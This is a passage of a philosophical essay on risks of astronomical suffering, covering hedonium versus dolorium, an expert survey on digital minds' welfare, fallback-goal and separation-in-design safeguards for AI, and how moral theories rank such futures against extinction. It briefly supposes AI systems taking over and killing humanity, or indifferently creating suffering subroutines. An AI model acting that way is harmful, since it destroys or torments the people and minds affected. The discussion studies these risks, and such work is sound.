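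Several people have given reasons to doubt that pleasure and pain are equal. Gwern, a commenter on Shulman's post, argued that a body has far more ways to be broken than to be healthy, so states of pleasure might be rarer and harder to maintain. The reply in the comments was that evolution linked pain to damage because the link was useful, and an artificial mind needn't have it. In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, Shriver draws on neuroscience to argue that pleasure and pain aren't symmetrical. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises the possibility that no pleasure is better than perfect contentment. If contentment means only the absence of anything bad, no amount of hedonium would add anything positive.

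Knutsson (2017) objects that we don't know what the units are. To say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, we would first need to know what counts as the same amount of each. One proposal defines a unit of pleasure or pain as the smallest difference a mind can notice, but a machine could be built to notice an enormous number of tiny differences without suffering very badly. Knutsson adds that even if *H* and *D* were equal, dolorium might be easier to build or take fewer resources to build.

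People might also make too little hedonium or dolorium to matter. In another comment on Shulman's post, a reader argued that settlers who spend their energy on reproducing will replace those who spend it on pleasure. The reader also thought the amounts of hedonium and dolorium would rise together, because powerful groups that want hedonium give their rivals a reason to threaten dolorium. Someone else asked whether promises of extreme pleasure might be just as common as threats of extreme pain.

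In an open world, a few enthusiasts creating hedonium (matter optimised for happiness) might be enough to make total happiness exceed total suffering. Lock-in matters because a ruler could ban hedonium altogether. Sotala and Gloor concluded from Shulman's argument that net suffering might be unlikely unless a singleton without compassion prevented people from creating it.

Shulman's argument is about total welfare, but Sotala and Gloor's definition counts lives. The hedonium in the table might be a single enormous mind. The total would still be +899 million, but the history would qualify as pan-generational net suffering because it would contain one good life and billions of bad ones.

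### People who seek good and people who seek harm

MacAskill's case for optimism is that many people try to make the world better for its own sake, while hardly anyone tries to make it worse for its own sake. According to *trish's shortform*, he therefore finds the very best futures somewhat plausible and the very worst much less so. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad things. He thinks that if humanity survives, the future will probably be less than a tenth as good as the best one we could feasibly achieve. A future a tenth as good as the best would still be far above zero.

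trish is very uncertain about this and finds the reasoning unpersuasive. One reader who disagreed thought that people who were as selfish as they are now, only smarter, would cooperate better and treat each other well. That may be true of people with power. It doesn't tell us what would happen to workers who had nothing to offer in return for better treatment.

Neglect could also make most lives bad, and DiGiovanni blames it for most of the suffering under slavery. Few people seek harm, which makes a universe of dolorium unlikely but does little to make a universe of slightly miserable workers less likely.

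The future could have positive expected value and still probably contain more suffering than happiness. Suppose the chance of a wonderful future worth +100 is 10%, the chance of a horrific one worth −100 is 0.1%, and otherwise the future is slightly bad, at −1. The expected value is about 10 − 0.1 − 0.9 = +9, but the chance of a negative total is 90%. MacAskill's asymmetry between the best and worst futures is a good reason to be optimistic about the expected value. But to show that pan-generational net suffering is unlikely, he would also need to show that the futures in between are mostly good.

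People's moral views might improve over time, which would make these middling futures better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* rejects two arguments for expecting most people to arrive at the right moral views and act on them, one based on how much people already agree and the other on moral progress so far. But happiness can outweigh suffering without that much agreement. It may be enough for people to want good lives for themselves and to avoid creating large numbers of minds that live badly.

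### Expert forecasts about digital minds

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about the future of digital minds for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Four reported no specific expertise.

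Caviola and Saad asked participants to suppose that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040 using machine learning, and to rate the expected collective welfare of all digital minds in existence ten years later. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). Among the 52 people who answered, the median rating was 5, the mean was 4.4, and 20% expected the balance to be negative.

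The optimists thought developers might design digital minds to be happy, partly because happy minds could be more productive and easier to sell. Training might also make minds enjoy succeeding at their tasks, and some minds might be able to change themselves to avoid bad experiences. The pessimists expected companies to treat digital minds as tools, optimise them for usefulness, and give them dull work without legal protection. Some worried that training could be painful, although the median estimate was that only 10% of digital minds' welfare would occur before deployment.

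Other answers in the survey give some support to the pessimists. The median participant thought humans would deliberately create only 37% of digital minds, and people can't plan for the happiness of minds they don't know they are creating. Participants also generally expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or enjoy life.

These forecasts are only weak evidence about a locked-in future. They cover the first ten years, before most of the population growth that would determine the total. Caviola and Saad also told participants to ignore minds with much less capacity for welfare than a typical human, which excludes the simple suffering subroutines that might be most numerous. The question was about expected welfare, so someone who thought a negative balance was more likely could still give a positive answer because of a small chance of enormous happiness. Caviola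 and Saad warn that their sample probably included too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Still, the answers show that a group of people who had thought about the subject leaned only slightly towards optimism.

### Fallback goals and separation in design

Researchers have proposed safeguards against several of these dangers. Sotala and Gloor argue that it should be much easier to give an AI goals that merely avoid causing vast suffering than to teach it everything people value. They suggest adding a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. For example, an AI's main goal might be to build a flourishing civilisation, and its fallback goal might be to keep the peace while people work out what went wrong.

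The tests can only detect a flaw in the main goal if they don't have the same flaw. If developers wrongly believe that digital workers can't suffer, they may build that belief into both the goal and the tests, in which case the fallback will never take over. People with different values would also have to agree on what counts as failure.

The choice of fallback goal matters too. Sotala and Gloor warn that if an AI's fallback goal is to reduce suffering, which seems an obvious choice, any other superintelligences could threaten to create suffering to get their way. A goal such as buying time gives them less to threaten it with.

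As a different safeguard, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed keeping the design of a powerful AI far from any design that would cause vast suffering. If an AI has a complete description of what humans value and tries to maximise those values, changing a plus sign to a minus sign could make it create everything humans most want to avoid. Yudkowsky would therefore never give it that description. Suppose an AI's only goal is to produce a vaccine. If that goal is reversed, the AI might destroy vaccines or prevent anyone from making them, which would be terrible, but it would lack the information needed to create a world worse than death. Rivals would also gain little by threatening it with suffering, since preventing suffering isn't one of its goals.

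An AI that doesn't care about suffering might build workers that feel pain if they helped it make vaccines faster. Separation in design therefore protects against reversed goals and threats but not against suffering subroutines. It would be safest for an AI whose limited task doesn't require creating other minds. Such an AI also couldn't be trusted to build a happy civilisation, so people would have to do that themselves or develop a different system later.

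General progress in alignment also has mixed effects. It would make an indifferent superintelligence less likely, but DiGiovanni warns that it could help a cruel ruler control his AI or turn a complete alignment failure into a near miss. He considers research on cooperation between AI systems a more robust way to reduce suffering, because it could help them settle disputes without threats.

The most useful research for suffering workers may be on suffering itself. Sotala and Gloor recommend studying its basis in brains and algorithms, which could show whether minds can work well without it. Bradley and Saad would delay creating AI systems that merit moral consideration until people know how to align them ethically. Any delay has to come before lock-in, because a regime that already depends on such workers could decide whether to do this research at all.

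## How moral views rank such a future against extinction

Classical utilitarians judge a history by its total happiness minus its total suffering, giving equal amounts equal weight. Sotala and Gloor concluded that a classical utilitarian might accept a net suffering outcome for the sake of later happiness, but would avoid a pan-generational one "under all circumstances".

A classical utilitarian would not always prefer extinction to a pan-generational net suffering outcome. Sotala and Gloor's definition counts lives, so it covers some histories in which total welfare is positive, and she would prefer those to no history at all. She would also prefer survival if the future was going to be happy but past misery kept the total for all of history below zero. If extinction were unavailable and every option was worse than it, she would choose the least bad one, which could still be a pan-generational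 net suffering outcome. She would be sure to prefer extinction only if it was an option and the future's total welfare was negative.

### How much suffering counts

Nobody knows which future survival will bring, so in practice people choose between risks. Suppose survival has a 0.9 probability of leading to a future worth +100 and a 0.1 probability of leading to one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 90 − 10 = +80, so a classical utilitarian prefers it to extinction despite the 10% risk of a future she considers worse than extinction.

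Suppose suffering counts *k* times as much as happiness. If the good future contains only happiness and the bad one only suffering, the expected value is 90 − 10*k*, and survival is better than extinction only if *k* is below 9.

Real futures would contain both happiness and suffering, which lowers the limit on *k*. If the good future contains 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and the bad future contains the reverse, their values at *k* = 1 are still +100 and −100. But the suffering in the good future is now also multiplied by *k*. If *q* is the chance of the bad future, survival is better than extinction only while *k* is below (110 − 100*q*)/(10 + 100*q*).

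| Chance of the bad future | Limit on *k* if futures are pure | Limit on *k* if futures are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 9 | 5 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

Someone who gives suffering a weight of *k* = 12 would prefer extinction to the mixed good future even if that future were certain. For people who give suffering this much weight, the amount of suffering in a mostly happy civilisation matters as much as the risk of a terrible one.

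Psychologists have studied how much weight ordinary people give to suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked participants what proportion of happy to unhappy people a population should have, and found that they weighed suffering more heavily than happiness. But in another of their studies, participants thought adding a happy person to a world was about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad. They rated these additions both to an empty world and to one that already held 10 billion people with neutral lives. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Stijn Bruers had only weak confidence in this second result, because he expects people's answers to depend on which populations they can choose between.

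Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* infers from the same research that the public's views, on average, support prioritizing the prevention of futures with many miserable beings. That may be right, but a weak asymmetry is no reason to prefer extinction. With a *k* of 2 and a 10% chance of the bad future, survival still ranks above extinction in the table.

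### Priority for the worst off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. They can therefore rank a future below extinction even if it contains more happiness than suffering. For example, 60 lives at +1 and 40 at −1 sum to +20, but if welfare below zero counts three times as much, the total is 60 − 120 = −60. Sotala and Gloor write that if a terrible future arrived, prioritarians would prioritize ending it over creating more happy lives.

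Happy lives pose a difficulty for prioritarians, who also give less weight to each further gain as a person becomes better off. If a good life contributes the square root of its welfare, one life at 100 contributes 10, while 11 lives at 1 contribute 11. Prioritarians would then have to prefer the 11 lives, even though they contain about a tenth as much happiness in total. Critics already object to total utilitarianism because it implies that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any number of excellent ones, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This version of prioritarianism has the same implication, but requires far fewer of those lives to outweigh the excellent ones.

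### When happy lives add nothing

Many people think it would be wrong to create a child who will be miserable, but see no comparable reason to create one who will be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. On this view, adding a bad life makes the world worse, while adding a good one makes it neither better nor worse.

This seems to favour extinction over almost any future. Among billions of future people some will surely be miserable, and if the happy ones count for nothing, no one makes up for them. Mogensen argues that this reasoning is mistaken, using a case with three possible worlds:

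| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World 2 only adds good lives to World 1, so by the asymmetry it isn't worse. World 3 seems better than World 2, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. World 3 therefore can't be worse than World 1, even though it contains a miserable person who doesn't exist in World 1. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because a neutral addition can cancel out a bad one.

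Even given greedy neutrality, the asymmetry can still rank a future in which suffering outweighs happiness below extinction. If Beom-seok's life were worth −5 and Csaba's +1, World 3 would not be better than any plausible World 2 in which both had good lives.

The greed can also cancel out benefits, which is the main problem for people who accept the asymmetry but want humanity to survive. Suppose Afryea's welfare rises from 5, its level in World 1, to 6, and Beom-seok comes into existence with a life worth 1. A world where both have 5 would be better than this outcome, because it is equal and has a higher total. But that world only adds a good life to World 1, so it isn't better than World 1. The outcome with Afryea's gain therefore isn't better than World 1 either. In the same way, billions of neutral lives could cancel whatever else is good about humanity's survival, even if they are all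 happy.

People who accept the asymmetry can still oppose extinction for the sake of those already alive. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that a catastrophe at the time of writing would have caused 7.6 billion premature deaths. This is a strong reason to prevent a sudden disaster, though it wouldn't apply if people gradually stopped having children. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes other theorists who think humanity's existence has value in addition to the welfare of future people, so they could object even to a peaceful end.

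David Benatar defends a more extreme view, on which coming into existence always harms the person who comes to exist. He argues that pain is bad for whoever feels it, but the absence of pleasure isn't bad unless someone is deprived of it. Mogensen responds by comparing lives that last two periods. Benatar accepts that a life with one unit of pleasure in each period and no pain is no worse than never existing. But a life with five units of pleasure in the first period and one unit of pain in the second seems better. If it is, then it is also no worse than never existing, even though it contains pain.

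### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

A strict negative utilitarian wants only to minimise suffering, so she ranks any future that contains suffering below the end of all sentient life, whether or not most lives in it are bad. Sotala and Gloor describe a related view, with roots in Epicureanism and Buddhism, on which happiness is just the absence of suffering. On this view, pleasure helps only by distracting us from cravings and discomforts, and no life can be better than an untroubled one.

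Other people think happiness can make up for ordinary suffering but not for the worst kinds. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points out that someone can hold this view and still think more happiness is good. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, examines a version called threshold negative utilitarianism. It holds that there is a level of lifetime suffering so terrible that adding even one life at that level makes the world worse, however many happy lives come with it. Anyone who accepts this must rank a future of 500 happy galaxies below extinction if one person in it suffers that much.

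Mogensen shows that this view follows from two premises many people would accept:

1. Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad.
2. However many good lives we add to the world, the addition makes things worse if enough slightly bad lives come with them.

He also assumes that we can always rank two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who are the same in both populations don't affect the ranking. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten million billion. This contradicts the first premise. The same contradiction follows for any number in place of a million, so one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. By the second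 premise, for any happy population, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs it. Since one tortured life is worse than that number of slightly bad lives, it outweighs the happy population too.

Mogensen doesn't ask his readers to accept this conclusion, and he doubts that our reactions to stories support it. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child, and a few citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child by using her. He reacts differently when he imagines that the child lives far away and the city has nothing to do with her misery, but rescuing her would destroy the city.

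Dropping the assumption that we can always rank two populations makes little difference. It still leaves the weaker conclusion that no amount of happiness can make up for a certain fixed number of tortured lives. If that number is ten billion and the future contains 10^28 people, an estimate Mogensen cites, it is reached when one life in every 10^18 is tortured.

We could instead reject the second premise by giving each life two scores, one for deeply important things such as autonomy and meaning, and one for minor pleasures and pains. To compare populations, we total each score separately and use the minor total only to break ties in the important one. One good life at (1, 0) and a trillion slightly bad lives at (0, −1) sum to (1, −1 trillion), which is better than no lives at all. A history could therefore have a trillion bad lives for every good one and still be better than extinction,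 as long as the bad lives were only just bad. Mogensen suggests this might apply to broiler chickens, whose lives some agricultural economists consider worth living. He expects that if those economists are wrong, they are not far wrong.

The view implies that one good human life could justify a trillion birds that can barely walk, which is hard to accept. It also needs a sharp line between minor pains and important ones.

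### The world-destruction objection

In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart asked what a negative utilitarian would do with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone who lives on will suffer at least a little, so it seems she should use it. Many philosophers consider this a decisive objection to negative utilitarianism. Mogensen thinks threshold negative utilitarianism faces a milder version of the objection, and he considers the view's apparent support for extinction its greatest drawback. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* criticizes this claim first.

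Mogensen, citing Simon Knutsson, notes that Smart's case leaves out animals. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, and nobody would be left to help them. The objection must therefore concern the end of all sentient life.

Other forms of utilitarianism have similar implications. If someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, total utilitarians would have to call the result an improvement. Most people find that appalling too, so Smart's case is a weak reason to prefer total utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism.

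It also matters whether a view ranks outcomes or tells us how to act. Threshold negative utilitarianism, as Mogensen defines it, only ranks outcomes, so someone can accept it and believe an empty world would be better, but still believe that killing people is wrong. Similarly, a doctor can think a patient would be better off dead and still have no right to kill him.

There are strong practical reasons against violence as well. A failed attempt could leave survivors in a ruined and more brutal world, where a terrible future is more likely. It would also discredit everyone who works to reduce suffering, and betray people with other values whose cooperation they need. Anyone unsure of their moral theory has a further reason not to do something irreversible that nearly every other theory condemns.

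These replies explain why a negative utilitarian shouldn't destroy the world, but she may still have to be glad if a natural disaster painlessly ends all sentient life. People who find that attitude unacceptable will still reject her view.

### Critical levels, averages and the dead

Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each life's welfare before adding up the total. If the critical level is above zero, they rank every future with negative total welfare below extinction, along with some futures in which everyone is mildly happy. With a critical level of 2, a billion lives at +1 count as −1 billion.

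A critical level can make it better to create one miserable person than several happy ones. If the level is +2, ten people at +1 count as −10 in total, while one person at −5 counts as −7. Short lives can also count as negative, even when they are happy. Hanson expects an economy of brain emulations to use many copies that exist for only minutes or hours. A copy could enjoy every minute and still fall below the critical level, because so little happiness fits into its life.

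Most wild animals would probably fall below the critical level as well. Mogensen observes that human destruction of wildlife would then hardly count against us, even if the animals' lives were worth living. Some defenders of the view avoid this by setting a lower level for animals with less sense of their own past and future, and a level of zero for those with none. But if the level for ants is zero, enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any number of flourishing humans. Avoiding such conclusions was one of the main reasons for adopting a critical level.

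Average utilitarians rank histories by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so they consider survival better than extinction only if future people will be better off on average than past people were. On additive views, such as total, critical-level and most prioritarian theories, the choice depends only on future lives, because past lives contribute the same amount whether or not humanity survives.

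| Average welfare in the past | Average welfare in the future | Verdict of the average view |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | Survival is better |
| +2 | +1 | Extinction is better |

In the first row, everyone from now on is miserable, but the average view still favours survival because earlier people were even more miserable. In the second, the average view favours extinction even though the future would be happy. If wild animals count and most of them have had bad lives, the past average may be so low that even a permanently miserable future would raise it.

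Parfit objected to the average view on the grounds that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". The same problem arises with distant aliens, whose welfare would change the average even if we could never affect them. This is a good reason to reject the average view, and to leave past welfare out of the choice between survival and extinction. The past might still matter in other ways. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as a valuable thing that already exists may care a great deal about its history, whether or not our ancestors were happy.

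### Rights

Rights-based theories start from what each individual is owed rather than from total happiness and suffering. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a future of vast suffering could be wrong under such theories because people, and perhaps animals, have a right to good treatment, or because a mind that suffers terribly and can't escape lacks meaningful autonomy. On these theories, a ruler who keeps billions of workers in misery wrongs each of them, and the happiness of a larger number of citizens doesn't excuse him.

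How rights-based theories rank such a future against extinction is less clear. Killing everyone to prevent such a future would violate their rights. If everyone freely chose not to have children, that would violate nobody's rights, since people who never exist have none. A rights theorist can therefore forbid the killing and permit the childlessness, even though both end humanity. She may also have little to say about suffering that nobody causes, such as that of animals on a planet without people.

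### Is preventing extinction good?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, tried to settle the matter from a broadly total view, on which good lives add value and bad ones subtract it. They began by imagining today's world spread across space. In this model, the expected value is positive if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with 1/10,000 as many neurons as a human counts for 1/10,000 of a human by the first method and 1/100 by the second, so the second gives the suffering of wild animals much more weight.

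Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what future people will want. Powerful agents will probably value some of the things we value, or things we are indifferent to, and are very unlikely to seek exactly what we consider bad. If they can shape the world as they wish, it should contain more good than bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that work against extinction often reduces the risk of lesser catastrophes and promotes peace between countries. They conclude that such work is positive in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences.

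Some who compare such a future with extinction give little weight to the idea that we should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether humanity ought to spread into space. This is because the futures with the most suffering are probably those in which indifferent or malicious agents are in charge, and those agents would make a worse decision than we would.

The argument from what people want is weaker for beings without power, as factory farming shows. Future agents could cause enormous suffering even while pursuing harmless goals, especially to digital minds, which may be even harder to sympathise with than animals.

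The total view also has an implication that many people reject, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the very repugnant conclusion. Suppose one world has a billion perfectly happy people at +100, for a total of +100 billion. Another has two billion people in agony at −100 and 400 billion people at +1, for a total of +200 billion. The total view ranks the second world higher. People who reject this conclusion may not think that a large happy population makes up for the misery alongside it, even if they agree with Brauner and Grosse-Holz about what the future will contain.

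Even if preventing extinction has positive expected value, the same effort may do more good by improving how the future goes if humanity survives.

### Who comes after us

The scoring so far gives extinction a value of 0, but another civilisation might take our place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, there would be a more than 50% chance that another species would develop a technological civilisation while Earth remained habitable. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, the chance that another civilisation takes our place is 75%.

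Suppose our own future has an expected value of +80, as in the earlier example, and a replacement civilisation would do equally well. Extinction then has an expected value of 0.75 × 80 = +60, so preventing it gains 20 instead of 80.

Replacement can also give people who care mostly about suffering a reason to want humanity to survive. If suffering counts 12 times as much as happiness and each future is purely good or purely bad, our expected future is worth 90 − 120 = −30. If the replacement would be equally bad, extinction is worth −22.5, which is slightly better than survival. But if the replacement would be twice as bad, extinction is worth −45, and survival is better. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think other civilisations might well be worse than ours, and that our descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Nobody has much evidence about how aliens or the descendants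 of other mammals would behave, so the possibility of replacement could favour either survival or extinction.

The ranking also depends on how humanity ends. MacAskill points out that if AI systems took over and killed everyone, they would probably build a civilisation of their own. We would then have to compare two civilisations to judge whether that outcome is worse than our survival, so knowing that a civilisation is better than none wouldn't be enough.

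### Choosing between risks

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Sotala and Gloor wanted the rule's users to remember that some existential catastrophes are worse than extinction, though they didn't reject the rule. Taken literally, maxipok treats all existential catastrophes alike. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of a future worth +100 and a 10% chance of extinction, worth 0, while another gives a 91% chance of the same future and a 9% chance of one worth −100. Maxipok favours the second policy, but a classical utilitarian would choose the first because its expected value is 90 instead of 82.

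Another rule, maximin, is to choose the action with the best worst case. Bostrom rejected it because he thought the worst case of every action was extinction, so under maximin we might as well "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Sotala and Gloor replied that outcomes worse than extinction are possible, so under maximin we should try to avoid those. This answers Bostrom's objection, but maximin also ignores probabilities, so it would rank certain extinction above a one-in-a-billion chance of a future worse than extinction.

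Because moral views differ so much on these trade-offs, Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that avoid them. People with different values could work together on anything that reduces the risk of extinction, vast suffering, or both, without increasing either risk. Their examples include research on aligning AI with human values and efforts to prevent arms races.

Such measures have to do more than keep humanity alive. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20%, and there is a 10% chance of a terrible future if humanity survives. The overall chance of a terrible future is then 8%. Halving the risk of extinction raises that chance to 9%, because survival is more likely. To avoid any increase, the measure would also have to lower the chance of a terrible future, given survival, from 10% to about 8.9%. A treaty that both prevented a war and made a dictatorship less likely might do this,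 but a bunker that only helped people survive the war would not.
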